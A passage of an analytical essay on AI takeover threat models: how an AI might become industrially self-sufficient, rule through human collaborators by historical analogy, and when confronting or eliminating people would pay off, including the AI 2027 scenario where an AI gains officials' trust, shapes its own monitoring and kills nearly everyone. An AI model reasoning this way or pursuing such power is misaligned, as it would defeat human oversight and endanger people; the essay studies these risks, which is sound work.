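Growth would also be slower at first. Today's economy makes too little machinery and raw metal to switch to automated industry at once, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

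Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, has explored the same idea. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases. In the first, AIs direct human workers. In the second, robots and factories build more robots and factories without human workers. The third is atomically precise manufacturing, or building things atom by atom. They discuss a case for doubling times as short as a week, and limits from natural resources.

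Resources may be a more serious problem than Binder's averages suggest. He argues that because mining is only about 1 per cent of output, even large increases in its cost would barely slow growth. He repeats in Forethought's *How Fast Is Post AGI Growth* that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* objected that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. Users would economise, as the reader accepted, and could recycle, but the objection points to a general weakness, which is that a table of 402 industries treats everything within an industry as interchangeable. It can show that an economy could afford more chipmaking machinery, but not whether anyone other than ASML could make a particular machine.

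Binder also allows for work that robots can't do. If people still had to handle one task in 20, he argues, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. This is the closure formula again, with c = 0.95 and people as the import. It's a good reply to economists who say that a few tasks that resist automation would prevent rapid growth. But an industry 20 times larger that still needed people for one task in 20 would stop if those people died or all refused to work. Binder's explosion could therefore happen without producing a self-sufficient AI population, so Lee could be right about independence even if Binder is right about growth.

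### Scavenging what people left behind

An AI might also rebuild industry slowly from the stockpiles and equipment that people left behind. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended this possibility in an exchange with a critic who thought people greatly underestimate how much AIs would need modern logistics.

Byrnes asked the critic to imagine that everyone on Earth dies at once, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Whenever the robots found another chip and panel, they would start another copy of the AI. They could also build more robots from scavenged parts. Byrnes thought that well-kept GPUs could last for decades, and that there were decent ones in houses on every street and hundreds of millions more in data centres. Students had already built fingerless robots for $20,000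 that could vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal.

The critic answered that the grid would collapse within days and generators would break down within weeks or months. He had suggested that AIs that took over before automating the economy might need 300 to 3,000 years to restart production. Byrnes replied that he had included the solar panel so that the AI would not need a grid. He admitted that many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but thought a good engineer could get around this with car batteries and common parts. The critic had missed the solar panel assumption and then conceded that such an AI could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and painfully.

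The GPU failure rates discussed above for data centres limit how long the AI could take to restart chipmaking. Suppose it collected 100 million working GPUs. At a failure rate of 6.25 per cent a year, the stock would fall to a million after about 74 years. At the 30 per cent a year used in *GATE*, it would take 15. Lee guessed that people who had lost only the chip industry's workforce might need decades to restart it. The AI would probably have enough time at the lower failure rate, but might not at the higher one.

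Byrnes thought that a simple chip industry would be much easier to build than the real one, which companies have optimised for cost. An electron beam machine is far simpler than an extreme ultraviolet one and can draw finer patterns, but it draws them bit by bit, which is too slow for any company to use in mass production. An AI with no competitors could fill warehouses a kilometre across with millions of these machines. This would remove the dependence on ASML, but lithography is only one of many processes needed to make a chip. The machines would also need their own electronics, which would have to come from the same shrinking stock.

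The scenario relies on two generous assumptions. Byrnes supposed that a human-level AI, including its ability to keep learning, would run on about one chip or less, whereas in 2026 the strongest models need whole servers. He also supposed that everyone had already died. Like the Polynesians who settled New Zealand, his AI has no inhabitants to fight, and nobody is there to destroy its two robots in the first week. Byrnes said explicitly that he was only trying to find where he and his critic disagreed. Their remaining disagreement was about timing. The critic thought that AIs would need to automate much of the economy before people stopped mattering, and that the years this took would give people time to make AI safer.

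### Machines that grow

Robots and chip factories are hard to copy partly because they need so many specialised suppliers. Living things reproduce without a supply chain. A bacterium, for example, makes a complete copy of itself from simple chemicals.

Cotra describes a separate route to self-sufficiency that could overtake the one based on robots. She imagines superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory work until they produce small, semi-biological machines that copy themselves. Eventually AIs might run inside something like bacteria, which would multiply within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Byrnes similarly argued that, since brains exist, it must be possible to grow brain-like computing devices from plants and oxygen in vats tended by robots.

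A reader commenting on *The Industrial Explosion* suggested that an AI might breed fruit flies in bulk and have them merge into large working "biorobots". Fruit flies can double their mass every one to three days. At two days per doubling, a kilogram of flies would become about a million tonnes in two months, if there were enough food for them. Metamorphosis already turns one kind of body into another, but nobody knows how to make flies merge into robots.

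Designs on paper also exist for non-living machines at this scale. Freitas and Merkle describe a manipulator arm, proposed by the engineer Eric Drexler, with about four million atoms in roughly 50 parts. If it placed a million atoms a second, it could handle its own mass in four seconds. They estimate that a chipmaking machine would take about 24 days to turn out its own mass in chips. These figures are why some people expect such machines to multiply extremely fast, but no one has built the arm.

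Lee didn't rule any of this out, but he compared it with flight. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, yet engineers are nowhere near building a machine that can land on a branch and run on a bird's food. A body that heals its own cuts may take decades to develop, even with clever AIs. Byrnes's critic similarly argued that any technology capable of replacing most logistics would need at least a year of real-world experiments. The AI would depend on people for as long as they ran the laboratories for those experiments. The chance is hard to estimate because it depends on how much faster than people a superintelligence could do science, and there has never been one to observe.

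### Industry away from Earth

AI systems could also build an industry where there were no people to confront. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) models how an industry on the Moon might begin with as little as 12 tonnes of equipment, landed over about 20 years. People would operate the machines remotely at first. The machines would make crude tools from local material, use them to make better ones, and gradually come closer to making everything the industry needed. By the end, the industry would have 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots, or as much as 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots if it grew faster.

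Rearranging the closure formula to c = 1 − M/T gives the closure that these figures require. If Earth sent only the 12 tonnes, the smaller industry would have made 92 per cent of its own mass, which is within the range of the older studies. The larger one would have made 99.97 per cent.

Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, thinks the possibility of an automated industrial base gives a capable AI less reason to fight. Machines don't need air or mild weather, and there is far more energy and material beyond Earth than on it. He suggests Mars, which has carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and metals. An industry there would need precision parts from Earth for perhaps decades or a century. An AI that wanted independence would therefore do better to cooperate with people while it built its industry than to attack its only supplier.

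He bases this on a model by Saklakov, in which an AI earns a reward r in each period and people may shut it down with probability p. It can pay a cost C once to remove that risk for good. It values a reward one period later at γ times its present value, where γ is slightly below 1. A simple version of the gain from confrontation is

Δ = r/(1 − γ) − C − r/(1 − γ(1 − p))

- r/(1 − γ) is what the AI expects to earn if it can never be shut down.
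- r/(1 − γ(1 − p)) is what it expects to earn if it stays under human control.

The AI confronts people if Δ is above zero. With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, fighting is worth 100 before subtracting the AI's losses from it, C, and staying under control is worth about 50, so the AI fights if C is below about 50. If moving industry off Earth cuts p to 0.001, staying under control is worth about 91, and the AI fights only if C is below about 9. Potapov adds that C is high early on, because a conflict would cut the AI off from the parts it still needs.

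But independence would lower C as well as p. Suppose C is 60 at first, so Δ is about −10 and the AI cooperates. If C has dropped to 5 by the time p is 0.001, because the AI no longer needs anything from Earth, then Δ is about 4 and the AI fights. Potapov doesn't claim that going off-planet would make an AI benevolent. His argument gives a good reason to expect peace while the AI still depends on people, but a weaker reason to expect peace to continue afterwards.

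## Ruling through people without a base of one's own

Potapov expects an AI to keep the peace with people as long as it depends on them. But rulers have often depended on the people they ruled, and some of these rulers had no home society to support them. An AI that could rule in the same way would not need its own factories before taking power, because its subjects would keep running theirs.

### The Mamluks of Egypt

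A mamluk was a slave soldier, and the Arabic word means "owned". Muslim rulers had bought such soldiers for centuries, usually as boys from outside the Islamic world, hoping that a soldier with no relatives nearby would be loyal only to his master. In the 1240s Sultan al-Salih Ayyub of Egypt bought large numbers of Kipchak Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea. He died in 1249, and the next year his mamluks helped defeat a French crusade, murdered his son and heir, and took power. The Mamluks ruled Egypt and Syria until the Ottomans conquered them in 1517.

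The mamluks kept up their numbers by buying boys, whom traders brought to Cairo. The sultan and his officers had the boys taught Islam, riding and fighting, and freed them at the end of their training. A freed mamluk could become an officer, and some became sultan. Mamluks' sons, who were born free, usually could not join the best regiments. But the descendants of one sultan, Qalawun, held the throne for most of a century, though often as figureheads for mamluk officers. From 1382 most sultans were Circassians from the Caucasus.

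The sultan's own corps seldom had more than about ten thousand men, in a country of several million. Egyptian peasants fed them. The sultan gave each officer the taxes of certain villages in return for keeping a set number of soldiers. Egyptian clerks, many of them Christians, did the accounts. The Mamluks also found their legitimacy locally. In 1261 Sultan Baybars installed a member of the Abbasid family as caliph in Cairo, three years after the Mongols had killed the last caliph in Baghdad. The new caliph had almost no power, but he could formally declare Baybars the rightful ruler.

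The Mamluks therefore had no home society in the sense used here. The Kipchaks of the steppe did not send armies to help them. But the Mamluks still depended on outsiders to supply the boys, who came by ship through the Bosporus. Sultans negotiated with the Byzantine emperor, who controlled the strait, and with the Mongol khans who ruled the steppe. These rulers had to be willing to trade, but they did not have to support Mamluk rule in Egypt. An AI that bought chips from people who knew nothing of its plans would be in a similar position.

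The Mamluks also resemble a misaligned AI in how they started. Egypt's ruler had bought them, trained them and put them in charge of his defence, so they did not have to invade. But they were the best soldiers in the country, so they could themselves force a village to pay its taxes, whereas an AI without robots would need people to do that for it.

### The East India Company's army

The English East India Company relied on other people for most of its fighting. By 1707 it had held its charter for over a hundred years and had been trading, negotiating and fighting in Asia (Sabaratnam, 2022). In 1757 its commander Robert Clive defeated the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal at Plassey with about 3,000 men, some two-thirds of them Indian. Clive had already made a deal with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's generals, to put him on the throne, and the general's troops mostly stood aside during the battle.

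In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the East India Company the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The Company used the money to pay Indian soldiers, called sepoys, who conquered more land, which yielded more taxes. By 1857 the Company had over 200,000 Indian soldiers, about five for every European soldier in India.

Some Indian rulers paid for the Company's troops. Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues, in *Cooperation and Empire*, describe how this began in Hyderabad, a state in southern India. The court of its ruler, the Nizam, saw the first British diplomats, who had to follow Indo-Persian forms of diplomacy, as possible clients or, at best, auxiliaries. The Nizam would cooperate only if the British gave him troops to use against his Indian rivals. Under a treaty of 1798 the Company stationed a permanent force in his country at his expense, and in 1800 he gave up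 territory to pay for it. He kept his throne, but because British soldiers protected him, he could no longer easily ignore a British diplomat's advice.

Unlike the Mamluks, the Company had a home society. Its officers, ships and many of its customers were British. Parliament lent it £1.4 million in 1773, when it ran short of money. In 1857 most of the sepoys in its Bengal army rebelled, and Britain sent thousands of troops to help put the rebellion down. Sikhs and other Indian soldiers also fought on the British side, and the Company's other two armies mostly stayed loyal. In 1858 the British government took over the Company's territories.

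So the Company is evidence that a conqueror can get most of its soldiers and money from the conquered, but not that it can do without a home society. The Company could turn to Britain when it was in trouble, and it needed to at least twice.

### Robinson's theory of collaboration

Many empires worked in much the same way. In *Non-European foundations of European imperialism* (1972), the British historian Ronald Robinson argued that local collaborators were essential at every stage of European empires, helping to create and preserve them and eventually contributing to their end. He wanted to explain how a handful of European governors had controlled the complex societies of Africa and Asia, and how fairly small nationalist elites had then persuaded them to leave.

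Robinson's idea covers more than direct rule. According to *Informal Empire*, collaboration made both formal and informal empire work. In an informal empire, a foreign power dominates a country that keeps its own government, as the British did in Hyderabad. An AI that governed through its advice to presidents and generals would rule in roughly this way.

Collaborators had their own reasons for helping a conqueror, as the Tlaxcalans did in Mexico, and did not have to think well of the conqueror. Ghulam Husain Khan had served the Mughal and Bengal governments, like his forefathers, and in the 1770s he offered his services to the British. He also described how corruption and misgovernment by Company officials were draining Bengal's wealth, at the expense of both the nobility and ordinary people. The historian Christopher Bayly called such men "uneasy collaborators". People might likewise work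 for an AI they expected to harm their country, if they thought it would win anyway and wanted to keep their careers.

Bührer and colleagues think Robinson focused too much on elites and drew too sharp a line between colonisers and colonised. They prefer the word "cooperation" because "collaboration" suggests treason to many readers. But they warn that "cooperation" can sound too friendly, since the colonial state usually used violence when people stopped cooperating.

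That violence needed collaborators too. David Hume pointed out that a sultan of Egypt could drive his subjects like animals but had to persuade his mamluk soldiers to follow him. An AI could force millions of people to work only if a smaller group was willing to coerce them, at least until it had robots that could do so.

### Takeover before self-sufficiency

In Kokotajlo's imagined war between human factions, the winning side's AI advisers use the people who obey them to put down rebellions by the people who don't. He thought this might require only better software for military drones, intelligence analysis and propaganda, with no new physical technology.

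Cotra, who proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone, agrees that a takeover could come before it. She finds it plausible that AI systems could rule the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. AIs that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient, however, would also destroy themselves. She also thinks AIs might reach self-sufficiency partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what the AIs need, perhaps in secret.

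*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo published in 2025 with the forecaster Eli Lifland and others, puts these events in the same order. In the version that ends badly, an AI called Agent-5 wins the trust of the company that built it and then of the US government.

| Date in the scenario | What the AI does | What it still needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2027 | Advises senior officials | Everything, and they could still "pull the plug" |
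| 2028 | Plans new industrial zones and directs the workers who build them | Labour, investment, materials and trade |
| 2029 | Joins with its Chinese counterpart in one successor, and robots take over most industry | Supplies from a few niche industries |
| Mid-2030 | Kills nearly everyone with biological weapons | Nothing |

The scenario puts people's last plausible chance to keep control in December 2027, about two and a half years before the killing. The AI has hardly any robots then. It could attempt a coup, but Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a note that it cares more about reliability than speed, and people still have the physical advantage, including nuclear weapons. So it works through existing politics.

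In 2028 the AI instructs workers through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. The workers come because the pay is very high. By the end of the year the zones make a million robots a month. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that trade with the human economy greatly speeds up early growth, and that the robots at first depend on human mines. The robot economy outgrows what people can supply only later.

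This is a story, so it shows that the order makes sense but not that any of it is likely. The AI's helpers act for ordinary reasons, such as wages, profit and fear of China, and most of them never choose to support an AI takeover.

The weakest part of the scenario is how easily officials come to trust the AI. According to the scenario, events could unfold as written even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That seems too strong. Typical lobbyists face rivals who want the opposite, and they rarely become the trusted adviser of nearly everyone in government at once. Agent-5 would benefit from having designed much of the monitoring system meant to expose it, but no lobbyist has that advantage.

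### A million helpers or a thousand

People's ability to resist such a ruler depends partly on how many of them it needs. Cotra guessed that AI systems now rely on tens of millions of people, and she would like to know when that number will fall to a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. She thinks that once it is in the thousands or hundreds, an AI could sustain itself with a few people it had coerced or who had willingly changed sides.

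One reason is secrecy. Suppose each helper knows the plan and has a probability q of reporting it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that none of H helpers reports it is

(1 − q)ᴴ

If each helper has a one in a thousand chance, q, of revealing the secret in a year, 100 helpers have about a 90 per cent chance of keeping it for that year, 1,000 have about a 37 per cent chance, and 10,000 have about a one in 22,000 chance. Threats could lower q, and a frightened friend or relative could raise it.

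Lee doubts that the number of people an AI needs could fall to thousands while it still needed people at all, because the remaining jobs would be scattered. He also argues that if a thousand human bodies were enough, the AI could instead use robots that broke down every week and keep repairing them. If he is right, an AI might need millions of people until shortly before it needed none, so a small conspiracy could sustain it only briefly.

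But Lee accepted the main idea of ruling through people. He thought an AI could in theory run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He did not think people would put up with it, or at least hoped they wouldn't.

He doubts that they would consent, and the number of workers is a poor guide to that. Tens of millions of people in Bengal paid taxes to the Company, but few had decided to support it. They paid because tax collectors came, as they had before Company rule. An AI that ruled through an existing government could depend on millions of workers while only a small number knew it was in charge. The rest would keep doing the same jobs for the same wages. To use their power, they would have to discover the truth, agree on it and stop work together. Even in 1857, after the Bengal army had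 rebelled, most soldiers in the Company's other armies kept obeying orders.

The kind of worker matters as well. Cotra asks whether an AI would need experts, or whether anyone could do the work by following its instructions. The AI could replace a labourer who refused, but if only a thousand engineers knew how to run the chip factories, they could stop it from getting new chips, and they would be few enough to organise. So needing fewer helpers does not always mean facing weaker resistance.

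### Would dependence restrain an AI?

The strongest claim for the power of such experts comes from *The Silicon Leash*, a post on dnhkng's personal blog. It argues that a superintelligent AI would depend on the human chip industry for at least 10 to 20 years and could not safely use force in that time. The post compares TSMC and Samsung, which buy the same lithography machines and spend similar amounts on research. In 2025 more than 90 per cent of TSMC's most advanced chips worked, against about half of Samsung's, and the post attributes the difference to experience that nobody has written down. When TSMC opened a factory in Arizona, it brought American engineers to Taiwan for 12 to 18 months of training. On this view, an AI that seized the factories would lose this knowledge because people would not share it with a conqueror.

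That is a good reason not to bomb Taiwan, but a less convincing argument against coercion. Soviet police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937, and he and other prisoners then designed a successful bomber, the Tu-2, in a prison workshop. Chipmaking involves many more people, and an unwilling engineer could ruin a batch of wafers without anyone noticing. But an AI that had quietly taken over a government would not have to force the engineers, who could keep working for TSMC.

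The post's own solution shows that dependence may do little to protect people's control. The post proposes a deal in which the AI runs the economy, since both sides need the economy to function. The deal would be cooperation if people could cancel it, but otherwise it would be a takeover in the sense used here, even if the AI kept its promises and everyone was well fed.

The Mamluks needed Egyptian peasants for more than two and a half centuries, so they had a reason not to wipe the peasants out, but the peasants gained no say in who ruled them. People who were hard to replace had most of the bargaining power. The Nizam obtained troops and kept his throne, and Ghulam Husain Khan had skills that the British lacked, while farmers in Bengal had much less to bargain with.

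Even rulers who depend on their subjects have less reason to keep them alive than it seems. In 1769 and 1770 a famine killed millions in Bengal, perhaps as many as a third of the population. The Company depended on Bengal's taxes, but its officials kept collecting them through the famine. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, reported that revenue in 1771 had been higher than before the famine and that officials had kept it up by force. On the Caribbean island of Hispaniola, Spanish settlers lived on the labour of the Indigenous Taíno but worked them so hard that, with disease and hunger, hardly any remained within a few decades. The settlers then brought in captives from other islands and enslaved Africans.

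In both places individuals wanted to get rich quickly and go home, leaving others to bear the later losses. A single AI that planned for the long term would not have this problem, but several AIs competing for the same resources might.

Dependence can also deter an AI only if it cares whether it continues to exist. In *AI 2027*, a single copy of the AI doesn't mind being shut down, because that happens all the time, but the copies as a group try to survive because survival helps them get everything else they want. An AI with long-term ambitions would therefore have good reason to protect the people who kept it running, while one that wanted a single thing done and didn't care what happened afterwards would not. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were after a score on a test, which another year of electricity would not have improved. An AI like that has less reason to seek lasting power,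 so dependence would restrain a would-be ruler better than an AI prepared to destroy itself along with everyone else.

### Waiting to become independent

A patient ruler could also use its time in power to end its dependence. The Existential Risk Observatory made this point in its reply to RAND, and added that conquerors rarely need to kill many people to gain control. The Netherlands, with some nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after Germany bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people.

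The Dutch example supports the point about numbers better than the point about AI. The bombing worked because the German army was already winning on the ground and could have bombed another city. The army's home society had supplied the aircraft and soldiers to carry out its threats. An AI without robots would first have to persuade some people to threaten the rest.

Whether the AI would wait is easier to work out. Suppose it has a chance p₁ of eliminating people successfully now and a better chance p₂ if it waits t years. If it values success one year later at γ times its present value, waiting is better when

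γᵗ × p₂ > p₁

Let p₁ be 0.8, p₂ be 0.9 and t be ten years. With γ = 0.99, the left-hand side is about 0.81, so the AI is slightly better off waiting. With γ = 0.95, it is about 0.54, so the AI would act now. *AI 2027* assumes a very patient AI, for which a few years' delay in colonising space hardly matters.

The wait would also give people time. In Robinson's account, collaborators helped to end empires as well as build them. Bührer and colleagues say that colonial states lost touch with their subjects when they replaced chiefs and other traditional collaborators with bureaucracies in the late nineteenth century, and that this was one of the main causes of decolonisation. An AI that replaced its human helpers with robots would run a similar risk, because the helpers would see their jobs disappearing while the AI still needed some of these people. In *AI 2027*, the helpers don't resist because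 they have generous incomes and the AI already runs much of the military.

The Mamluks and the Company always needed their subjects, so there is no historical case of such a ruler waiting until it could do without them. How long an AI would have to keep people cooperating depends on how soon industry could be automated. If it took power in 2030, it might need their cooperation for only a few more years on Cotra's forecast, but probably for several decades on Lee's.
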